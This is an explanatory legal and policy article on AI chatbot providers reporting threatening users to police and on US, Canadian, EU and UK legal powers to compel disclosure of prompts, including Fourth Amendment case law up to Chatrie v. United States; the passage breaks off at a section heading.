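US law mostly lets providers decide whether to report threats. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars email companies and similar services from disclosing what their customers write, but a provider may give the text to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model. If it doesn't, providers have more freedom to report because the Act's general ban on disclosure doesn't apply.

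The exception permits disclosure but does not require it. It also applies much more clearly to an attack planned for tomorrow than to one that might happen next year, so a company that lowers its threshold for referrals has to rely on the exception in weaker cases. The police can also request an emergency disclosure. Governments made 28 such requests to OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency*.

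US federal law requires a provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. Large providers that repeatedly fail to report risk fines of up to $1 million. Since 2024, providers have also had to preserve the reported material for a year.

OpenAI made 126,597 CyberTipline reports from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. That was 69% more than the 75,027 it made in the same months of 2025. OpenAI explains in its 2025 report that it may submit several reports about one user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports on the most serious cases, so the figures don't show the number of offenders. The increase could reflect more abuse, more users, better detection or a combination of these.

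Even so, OpenAI sends roughly 300 times as many CyberTipline reports as reports of possible violence. The legal duty is one reason, but abuse images are also easier to identify. Possessing one is a crime in itself, and software can recognise a known image by its hash, a digital fingerprint. A violent message may be evidence of a future crime, or it may be fiction, anger or a bad joke, and software can't distinguish between these by matching hashes.

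### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company examines files on its own servers and hands over what it finds, the police can normally look at the same material without a warrant, as long as they go no further than the company did. But if the company was acting as the government's agent, the Amendment applies to the company's search too. To decide this, courts generally ask whether the government knew of and went along with the search, and whether the company had reasons of its own, such as wanting to keep criminals off its service.

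The legality of a search can depend on who examined which files. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one image attached to an email to the hash of a known abuse image. AOL forwarded the email and its four attachments to NCMEC, where an analyst opened everything. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government entity, or at least the government's agent, and that the analyst had gone further than AOL, where no one had opened the email. The same court later allowed the evidence against Ackerman because the investigators had acted in good faith.

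In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to images that Google employees had previously viewed and classified. A police officer then opened Wilson's attachments without a warrant, although no one at Google had opened them. The Ninth Circuit ruled that this was an unlawful search because the officer learned more from the images than Google's match had revealed, and it overturned the conviction. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had accepted similar searches, so whether police need a warrant depends partly on where the case is heard.

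These cases concerned images, and courts may treat conversations differently. But if the same reasoning applies, human review helps keep the evidence admissible as well as protecting the user, because police who read a conversation that OpenAI's reviewers have already read are repeating a private search. If OpenAI attached a year of other chats that no one there had opened, the police would be wise to get a warrant before reading them. They might also need a warrant to read the flagged conversation if the referral was fully automatic.

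The rulings also complicate any plan to require providers to look for threats. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that drug tests were government searches when railway companies carried them out under federal regulations. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for violence, defendants could argue that each scan was a warrantless government search, and some might get the evidence excluded. The law on abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search.

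### Why most alarms are false

Very few users are planning to kill anyone, which makes even an excellent detector wrong most of the time. Suppose a provider has a billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. Its detector catches 99% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else. All of these inputs are invented, and the detector's accuracy is generous. It produces

1,000 × 0.99 = 990 correct alarms

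999,999,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000 false alarms

so the chance that a flagged user is really planning violence is

990 / (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1%

A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent users would raise a million false alarms, and only one alarm in a thousand would be correct.

This doesn't make the detector useless. It has raised the odds from one in a million to about one in a hundred, and someone can now read the conversations. Suppose the reviewers clear 99% of the innocent people and recognise 90% of the dangerous ones:

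| Stage | Planning violence | Innocent | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 990 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| After human review | 891 | About 1,000 | About 47% |

Human review turns an unusable list into one the police could use, but more than half of the people on it are still innocent. The reviewers also dismissed 99 people who were planning violence, while the detector missed ten. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake in reviewing the Tumbler Ridge account. Its detector had flagged the account, so a more sensitive one would not have changed the outcome.

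After such a case, a provider may naturally want its reviewers to report more people. If they then recognise 97% of the dangerous users but clear only 95% of the innocent ones, they refer 960 dangerous people instead of 891, and about 5,000 innocent people instead of 1,000. For each additional dangerous person, the provider reports nearly 60 more innocent people to the police. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do next. The chance of preventing a murder justifies the minor intrusion of a phone call, but armed officers at the door can traumatise or even kill someone.

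Reviewing 101,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 17,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly nine people. A large AI company can easily afford to hire them. Yet the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. Either real detectors produce many more alarms than the one in this example, or the company has hired too few people to read them.

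The harm to users is harder to reduce. In the example, strangers read the private conversations of 100,000 innocent people, many of whom were probably writing about the worst moments of their lives. The Pulitzer Center's article describes Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

### Whether the law should require reports

After Tumbler Ridge, the Canadian government came under pressure to make reporting compulsory but decided against it, at least for now. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), introduced on June 10, would instead require chatbots to interrupt users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service where they can talk to a human. Operators would also have to report to a new Digital Safety Commission what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify the police,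 as well as how often they did so, which agencies they notified and in what circumstances. The public version of these reports would leave out the circumstances.

Those rules would supply some of the information missing from OpenAI's figure of 200. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by admitting that it has none, although few would want to do so publicly. A review after five years would consider whether to require reports to the police. *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) supports this approach. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that compulsory reporting of private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but had wanted more (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). The bill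 was not yet law on December 1, 2026, when Geist gave evidence to a parliamentary committee that was still hearing witnesses (Geist, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

The main argument for a duty to report comes from a case about a therapist. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most US states now recognise some version of this duty. The Cobb County Courier's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* applies the same logic to AI, arguing that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it shouldn't stay silent.

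The comparison is weaker than it looks. Poddar's therapist did notify the campus police, who detained him briefly and let him go, but no one warned Tarasoff. A duty to report to the police would therefore not have saved her. A therapist has also met the patient and is trained to assess them, while a reviewer at an AI company has only the text a stranger typed. The American Psychiatric Association told the court that even therapists can't reliably predict violence.

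Mental-health professionals also worried that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them. Some evidence suggests that this matters. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states that introduced such laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. One study of therapists can't establish what would happen with chatbots, and people who don't know about a reporting rule won't change what they type. But the result is a reason to doubt that more reporting always saves lives. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before they tell anyone else, and a chatbot that persuades them to call a crisis line could do more good than a police report.

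Civil-liberties advocates are more concerned about the incentives. A company that fails to report a killer faces public outrage and perhaps a fine, while one that reports a harmless user will rarely suffer for it. In March, Geist (2026) recalled that critics of an earlier Canadian proposal had predicted over-reporting for this reason and objected to deputising platforms as police. Even Bill C-34 could have this effect, according to an *Epoch Times* commentary republished by a Canadian civil-liberties group. With unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, a cautious company might well monitor and disclose more than the bill requires.

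The bill does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, according to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. But a chatbot can't interrupt everyone who expresses an intention to kill unless some system checks every message. Because this check happens in real time, it needs no stored log. The bill exempts private messages. Cheng reports that when the minister, Marc Miller, announced the bill, he spoke of a need to balance privacy with regulation and noted that the law would not apply to apps like WhatsApp or Signal. The bill would therefore not cover a threat typed to a friend on WhatsApp, but it would probably cover the same words typed to ChatGPT. Geist sees little difference between a chatbot conversation and an email, a text message or a search query. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) statement lists the constitutional protection against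 unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 US states in 2026. Gluck and Fryc, who compile the tracker, note that rules on responding to harm often focus on self-harm but can include emergency reports to the police. The best-known enacted laws, California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions, require operators to refer users at risk of suicide to crisis services. The federal duty to report child abuse material doesn't cover threats of violence.

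According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the April version of California's AB 1988 would require a companion chatbot to pause after two credible crisis expressions within 72 hours and direct the user to the 988 crisis line. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that these expressions include an intention to harm other people. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model for legislators from the US campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would bar companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant.

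Courts could create a duty before any legislature does. The family of a girl seriously injured at Tumbler Ridge is suing OpenAI for negligence, and the therapist's duty in California also began with a negligence suit by a victim's family. If the girl's family wins, AI companies may start reporting many more users to avoid being sued, regardless of their published thresholds.

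## The legal orders that compel a provider to hand over prompts

A provider can usually choose whether to report a user to the police, but it must obey a valid legal order that the police present unless a judge cancels or narrows it. In the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, most of these orders come under the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that also limits what providers may disclose voluntarily.

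### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

Section 2703 of the Act gives investigators three main ways to demand data. The easiest to obtain is a subpoena, which a prosecutor or grand jury can issue without a judge's approval. The data only has to be relevant to an investigation. Investigators can use a subpoena to get a user's name, address, payment details, IP addresses and session times.

For other non-content data, such as which of a provider's features someone used, investigators need a court order under section 2703(d). To get one, they must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

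Police normally need a search warrant to obtain prompts and outputs. The judge must find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the account contains evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what the police may take.

The law defines content as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A classifier's self-harm score describes a communication's meaning, so requiring a warrant seems safer. If a court instead accepted OpenAI's view that classifier scores are metadata, the police could get them without showing probable cause.

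The Act also has old exceptions that let the government obtain some content without a warrant. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) explains that, under some interpretations, these cover text that is more than 180 days old or has already been opened by the user. Chatbot users normally read an answer within seconds, so the exception for opened text could cover almost everything in a prompt log. Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement team for 13 years, want Congress to require a warrant for all content.

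In practice, large technology companies have insisted on a warrant since 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled that the Fourth Amendment protects stored email. OpenAI's policy, in effect since January, requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" before its US company gives content to American police (OpenAI, 2026). xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy. It asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", according to *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026).

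### Whether a chatbot fits the 1986 categories

The Act applies only to two kinds of company. An electronic communication service (ECS) lets users send or receive electronic communications, as an email provider does. A remote computing service (RCS) offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. In 1986, an RCS might have been a firm that processed a hospital's records on its own mainframe.

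A chatbot works more like a mainframe than a mailbox, because the user sends text to a distant computer that processes it, returns a result and usually stores both. Pell and Salgado argue that a prompt counts as the contents of an electronic communication even though no second person receives it, because Congress knew in 1986 that people would upload data for their own use. Pfefferkorn, who studies surveillance law at Stanford, adds that courts have treated transmissions between a person and a website as electronic communications for over 20 years. Her argument better supports treating the prompt as an electronic communication than treating the company as an electronic communication service (ECS) or a remote computing service (RCS). In 2005, a federal court in New York held that the airline JetBlue did not become either one merely because customers sent it data through its website.

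The federal government seems to think the Act covers chatbots. When a Homeland Security agent applied for a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data in 2025, the affidavit cited the Act's provisions on both categories. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the police need a warrant, but she admits the agent may simply have copied the wording from a template for email.

There is a serious argument that the Stored Communications Act does not cover prompts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the law does not apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. If someone writes a letter to a bank, the bank is the recipient, not the postal service. A court could decide that a person who types a question to ChatGPT is likewise writing to OpenAI.

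The other argument concerns what companies do with the text. The Act protects material held by an RCS only if the provider isn't authorised to access it for anything beyond storage or processing. In 2024, the California Court of Appeal ruled that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act altogether because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business. The case began when Adrian Pina, accused of murdering his brother, sought records from the brother's social media accounts. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the decision, according to *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a case summary by the law firm GMSR.

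The same reasoning could remove the law's protection from any consumer chatbot whose maker trains models on users' conversations. A business API would be at less risk if the provider promises not to train on the data, although the provider may still read prompts to look for misuse. A user's privacy from the police could then depend on a training setting, which is a strange result for a privacy law. The California court's approach would also exclude much of modern email and social media from protection, so other courts may be reluctant to follow it.

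Most specialists expect the Stored Communications Act to apply to chatbots. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* thought that many chatbots were probably both electronic communication services (ECS) and remote computing services (RCS), but accepted that a court could disagree because the Act's definitions are outdated.

If a chatbot fits neither category, neither the Act's warrant requirement nor its ban on voluntary disclosure applies. Investigators could demand prompts with a subpoena, and the user would have to rely on the Fourth Amendment, whose application to chatbots is unsettled. OpenAI's demand for a warrant would then be a company policy, which OpenAI could change or a court could override. The police would also lose their power under the Act to require a provider to freeze an account on request.

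Even if the Act applies, it doesn't require courts to exclude evidence that the police obtained by violating it. To get that evidence excluded, a defendant usually has to show that the police also violated the Constitution. Pell and Salgado propose adding an exclusion rule to the Act.

### From the preservation letter to the user's notice

The tenant asked Claude on February 10, 2026, about leaving a lease early, and deleted the chat on March 1. Suppose a fire damages the building on March 15 and the police suspect the tenant. Fire investigators have used chatbot records before. In the prosecution over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, the government cited a question to ChatGPT about whether someone is at fault for a fire their cigarettes started, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

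The police don't yet have enough evidence for a warrant, so on March 20 they send Anthropic a preservation letter under section 2703(f). The letter obliges the company to keep the records it already has for 90 days, until June 18. A second letter would extend this to September 16. Anthropic doesn't disclose anything at this stage, but it has to save a copy of someone's private conversations. No judge reviews either letter, and the police don't have to give a reason for their suspicion. Dincer and Mulvey (2019), in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account*, call this practice a loophole. They wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union, which was asking a federal appeals court to restrict it.

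The date of the letter affects whether the chat can still be preserved. On March 20, the deleted chat is probably still in Anthropic's back-end storage, because the company has until March 31 to remove it. If the police had written on April 2, the chat would normally have been gone, unless a classifier had flagged it or the tenant had sent feedback on it. A temporary Gemini chat from February would already have been deleted, while an undeleted ChatGPT conversation would still be stored years later. OpenAI warns investigators that, without a preservation request, it may not retain records in the normal course of business.

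A preservation letter applies only to records that exist when it arrives. The Justice Department tells prosecutors in its manual not to use one to make a provider save future messages. To collect conversations as they happen, police need a wiretap order, which is harder to get than an ordinary warrant. Zero data retention therefore protects old conversations from criminal investigators, but they could still collect future ones with a wiretap order.

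After a judge signs a warrant, Anthropic's lawyers first check whether it is valid and how much it covers. In its *Government Requests Report*, Anthropic promises to challenge or reject requests that are too broad, vague or otherwise legally deficient. OpenAI requires the police to identify the account unambiguously, specify the categories of data and give a time period. It provides only the data the order specifies.

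These checks can exclude a lot of material. A warrant for the tenant's conversations between March 1 and March 15 would not include the question about the lease, which dates from February. But if the warrant covers the whole account since January, the police will probably also receive the tenant's questions about a heart condition. Federal rules allow investigators to copy a large set of electronic data and search it for the relevant parts later.

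A provider may also have trouble getting a court to hear its objections. In 2017, New York's highest court ruled that Facebook could not appeal a judge's refusal to cancel 381 warrants for its users' accounts. Negotiating with the police may be quicker than going to court, but outsiders rarely see what a company asked for or gave up.

Anthropic would then tell the tenant about the request unless it believed the law prohibited this or there was an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. OpenAI promises to give notice before disclosing anything, with similar exceptions. These promises matter because the Act doesn't require the government to notify the user when it has a warrant.

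Under section 2705(b), a judge can issue a gag order that stops the company from telling the user if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead someone to destroy evidence or intimidate witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation. The Act sets no maximum length, although a 2017 Justice Department policy generally limits prosecutors to requesting orders of a year or less. OpenAI notifies the user when the order expires, by which time the police may have had the conversations for months.

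A gag order that bars a provider from telling a user about a demand also prevents the user from objecting to it. If a tenant's account contains drafts of messages to a lawyer, only the tenant may know which passages are confidential. *Data Proxies for the Stored Communications Act* (Kris, 2026) suggests letting customers appoint an independent person in advance to defend their rights when the provider can't contact them. This could work for a company with valuable secrets, but few individuals would appoint someone before using a chatbot.

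### National security demands

The US government has separate powers for intelligence investigations and uses them with much more secrecy. A National Security Letter is a demand from the FBI for limited information about a customer, such as a name, an address and the length of service. The FBI doesn't need a judge's approval, but a senior FBI official certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can usually forbid the company to mention the letter, though the company can ask a court to review the ban.

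The government can't use a National Security Letter to obtain prompts or outputs. The communications version, under section 2709, applies to electronic communication services but not to remote computing services, so the provider of a chatbot that was only a remote computing service would have a good argument against complying with one. Anthropic reports receiving between 0 and 99 national security demands of all kinds in 2024.

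The government can get content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. For a traditional surveillance order, it has to show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The court meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for a separate order for each target. The court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the government directs companies to hand over the communications of foreigners it reasonably believes to be abroad. The US intelligence director's office estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Americans can't be targets, but the government can collect what they write to a target. If a target's AI agent retrieves emails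 from the target's mailbox, the government might also collect those that Americans sent.

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates, and that a company that disobeys a court order enforcing a directive can still be held in contempt. The court reportedly renewed its approval of the surveillance in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives March 17, 2027, as the date collection must stop unless Congress acts. After that, the government would generally need an order for each target.

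In late November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for a renewal before the new Congress takes office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want to require a warrant for searches of Americans' communications in the collected data. This would not protect foreign ChatGPT users outside the United States.

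Section 702 very probably reaches AI providers, though no public ruling settles the question. The law covers any ECS or RCS, so specialists who think chatbots fit those 1986 categories should expect section 702 to cover them too. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it also had a catch-all for other communication providers with access to people's messages. Companies have had some success in arguing that they aren't covered. ZwillGen says rulings by the surveillance courts favour a company whose service doesn't help users communicate, or which has no technical access to their communications. But in 2024, Congress widened the catch-all to include service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels and restaurants. An AI company runs servers that store its users' text, so it would find it hard to argue that it falls outside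 that definition.

Short retention offers limited protection against section 702, because the government can require a provider to hand over a target's new messages as they arrive.

### Demands from outside the United States

The Stored Communications Act generally stops a US provider from giving content directly to a foreign government, even if that country's courts order it to. Foreign police have traditionally had to send a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, so that American officials could obtain a US warrant for them. This often takes months, so the data may be gone unless someone asks the provider to preserve it. Several governments have tried to shorten the process or to control what data providers have available:

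| Law | Status | Can it require a provider to keep data? | Can it require a means of access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CLOUD Act | In force since 2018 | Only existing data, after a request | No |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Applicable from August 18, 2026 | Only existing data, for 60 days with a possible 30-day extension, or longer once a demand for the data is on its way | No |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Law since 2016, amended in 2024 | Yes: non-content data for up to 12 months | Yes |
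| Canada's Bill C-22, as introduced | Introduced in March 2026 | Yes: some non-content data for up to a year | Yes, but not if it creates a systemic vulnerability |

Under the CLOUD Act, US orders apply to data that a provider controls anywhere in the world, so moving a log from Virginia to Dublin doesn't put it beyond an American warrant. Complying with such an order can conflict with the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign orders. The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send their own orders directly to US companies. Britain has had such an agreement since 2022 and Australia since 2024. The British agreement bars British authorities from targeting Americans or anyone in the United States, and the Act prohibits any agreement from requiring companies to be able to decrypt data.

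Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the 1986 definitions of electronic communication service (ECS) and remote computing service (RCS) still help determine the reach of both section 702 and the CLOUD Act. A ruling that chatbots are neither would therefore affect foreign investigations as well as American ones.

Under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation, authorities in one member state can send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for content need a judge's approval and are generally limited to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Under OpenAI's January policy, French or German police normally have to go through the Irish authorities, because an Irish company provides ChatGPT to users in the EU. If the Regulation covers ChatGPT, a French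 judge can order the data without going through those authorities.

It is debatable whether the Regulation covers chatbots, though. It applies to communications and internet infrastructure companies, and to services that let users communicate with each other or for which storing users' data is a defining feature. ChatGPT's saved history, file library and memory suggest that storage has become one of its main features. The provider of a chatbot that deleted everything after each session would have a better case for exemption.

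British law avoids this problem because the Investigatory Powers Act defines communications to include signals between a person and a thing, which fits a chatbot conversation. With a judicial commissioner's approval, the government can serve a retention notice that makes a company store non-content data for up to a year. It could therefore require a provider to record when someone used a chatbot and from which IP address, but not to keep the prompts. A separate technical capability notice can require the company to maintain a way to give the authorities access, including by removing encryption it has applied itself.

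Canada's government dropped an attempt to pass similar powers quickly in 2025, then introduced Bill C-22 in March 2026. The bill defines an electronic service to include creating, storing or processing information, which would easily cover a chatbot. Regulations under the bill could require designated "core providers" to build access capabilities and keep certain metadata, but not the content of communications. Ministers could also issue secret orders to individual companies. Parliament may have changed these terms since the bill was introduced.

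A duty to build a means of access would change little for today's chatbots, because their providers can already read the text on their servers. It would matter much more for a service designed to prevent its operator from reading stored conversations. In early 2025, the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide this kind of access to encrypted cloud backups, and that February Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new users in Britain.

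## Constitutional protection for prompts held by a company

If the Stored Communications Act doesn't protect an American's prompts, the Fourth Amendment still might, because it bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Police generally need a warrant to search. But for decades, the Supreme Court held that taking someone's records from a company usually didn't count as a search.

### Bank records and dialled numbers

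In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device attached to the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Since then, courts have mainly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that Mitch Miller's claim to privacy in his bank records failed this test. Federal agents suspected him of making untaxed whiskey and had used subpoenas to get copies of his cheques and deposit slips from two banks. The Court reasoned that he had given the information to the banks voluntarily and that their employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, so he had taken the risk that a bank would pass it on to the government.

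The Court extended this reasoning to telephones in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). After a robbery victim began receiving threatening calls, the police, without a warrant, asked the phone company to record the numbers that their suspect, Michael Lee Smith, dialled from home. The Court held that they didn't need a warrant because Smith had voluntarily given the numbers to the company to place his calls.

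These cases established the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The doctrine is easiest to defend when the other person chooses to talk, because anyone who tells a friend a secret knows that the friend might go to the police. But the government demanded Miller's records from his banks, and it isn't obvious why the risk that a bank might volunteer records should allow the government to compel the bank to hand them over.

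*Smith v. Maryland* also has a limit that matters for prompts. The Court distinguished the case from *Katz* on the ground that the phone company's device recorded the numbers Smith dialled but not what anyone said. A ChatGPT user's IP address resembles a dialled number, while the text of a question is much closer to the phone booth conversation in *Katz*.

### Email and phone location

In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected a broad reading of the doctrine that would have left every email on a company's server unprotected. Investigators pursuing Steven Warshak for fraud had obtained about 27,000 emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that they had needed one, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed them to obtain the emails without one.

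The judges compared email to letters and phone calls, which the Fourth Amendment protects even though a postal worker could open an envelope and an operator could listen in. They gave two reasons why *Miller* was different. Miller's cheques were simple business records, whereas an email can contain almost any kind of confidential information. Miller also gave his information to the bank so that the bank could use it, whereas Warshak's provider was only an intermediary between him and the people he wrote to.

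The court also warned that customers might no longer have a reasonable expectation of privacy if their provider told them it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" their emails. Both this warning and the point about intermediaries complicate chatbot users' claims to constitutional protection.

The Supreme Court first limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had used a court order that didn't require probable cause to get records of the cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining these records was a search. It found location records far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers. It also doubted that Carpenter had shared them in the ordinary sense, because a phone generates them automatically and having one is practically necessary in modern life.

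The Court called its decision narrow. The ruling covered seven or more days of location records, and the justices did not say whether police could obtain records for a shorter period without a warrant.

### Chatrie v. United States

The next major case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), also began with a robbery. On May 20, 2019, a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. He seemed to be talking on a mobile phone as he approached, but the police couldn't identify him. On June 14 they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The opinion describes how the police used it to narrow down the suspects.

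Google held the data because many of its users had switched on Location History, a feature that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. The police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union. Google first gave them an hour of anonymised data on the 19 users inside it. It then gave them two hours of data on nine of those users, including where they went outside the circle, and finally identified three. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery. The records also showed innocent users' trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

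The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but allowed the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit split seven to seven over whether there had been a search.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that there had. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, pointed out that Location History was more precise than Carpenter's records. It placed a phone within about 20 metres, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building someone was on. The phone company had logged Carpenter about 101 times a day, in areas of up to four square miles.

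Kagan also argued that Location History belonged more to the user than cell tower records do. Most people never look at those records, but many used Location History as a journal, to remember a restaurant or retrace a holiday. She compared it to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. This comparison may matter more for chatbots than anything the Court said about location.

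The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that a single visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer can be private, and that the Fourth Amendment has never exempted small intrusions. By the same reasoning, police could not avoid the Amendment by arguing that they had demanded only one short conversation with Claude.

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. Unlike the records in *Carpenter*, Location History was optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly urged people to enable it, sometimes warning that their phones wouldn't "work correctly" otherwise, without explaining how much it would record. She also saw no sensible way to make a constitutional right depend on a feature's popularity. She wrote that sending an email or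 saving a photo requires a choice too, and that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have discarded both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He asked instead whether the government had searched Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the words the Amendment uses for personal property. Google called the data "your" information in its terms and let Chatrie edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch concluded that the data was Chatrie's property even though Google stored it and had permission to use it, just as a car still belongs to its owner after a valet takes the keys.

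Justice Samuel Alito, in the main dissent, argued that *Miller* settled the case because Chatrie had given Google his location in exchange for a service and Google used it for its own business, including advertising. Google had also told users that it might share the information with law enforcement. Alito warned that under the majority's reasoning, police might soon need a warrant for every kind of digital record, including Google searches, which he considered squarely within the third-party doctrine. He would presumably say the same about prompts.

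Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of Alito's reasoning, but in her own one-paragraph dissent she accepted *Carpenter* and objected only that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his "public movements". A question typed at home about a heart condition isn't a public movement, so her vote in a case about prompts is harder to predict than Alito's.

### What the Court left undecided

The Court held that the police had conducted a search but left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and whether the police had shown probable cause at each of the warrant's three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the last two steps were unlawful. The warrant let officers choose, without returning to a judge, whose data to examine more closely, and they initially asked for more data on all 19 users.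 According to Jackson, they reduced the number only because Google insisted.

The Fourth Circuit has since scheduled a new oral argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (October 20, 2026). A former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged it to find the warrant too broad, Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports. One day after the ruling, the Supreme Court also set aside two earlier geofence decisions, from Texas's highest criminal court and the Eleventh Circuit, and sent the cases back for reconsideration, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026).

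Chatrie will probably not benefit from the ruling. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply, which would keep the evidence in the case even if the warrant was invalid. The exception also kept the evidence in *Warshak*. A defendant whose case establishes a new privacy right often doesn't benefit from it, because the police could not have known about the right when they acted.

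*Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland* also remain good law, so the third-party doctrine probably still covers a user's name, payment details and IP address. The police could therefore find out who owns a ChatGPT account without a warrant, even if the conversations in it had full constitutional protection.

### Whether the reasoning covers prompts

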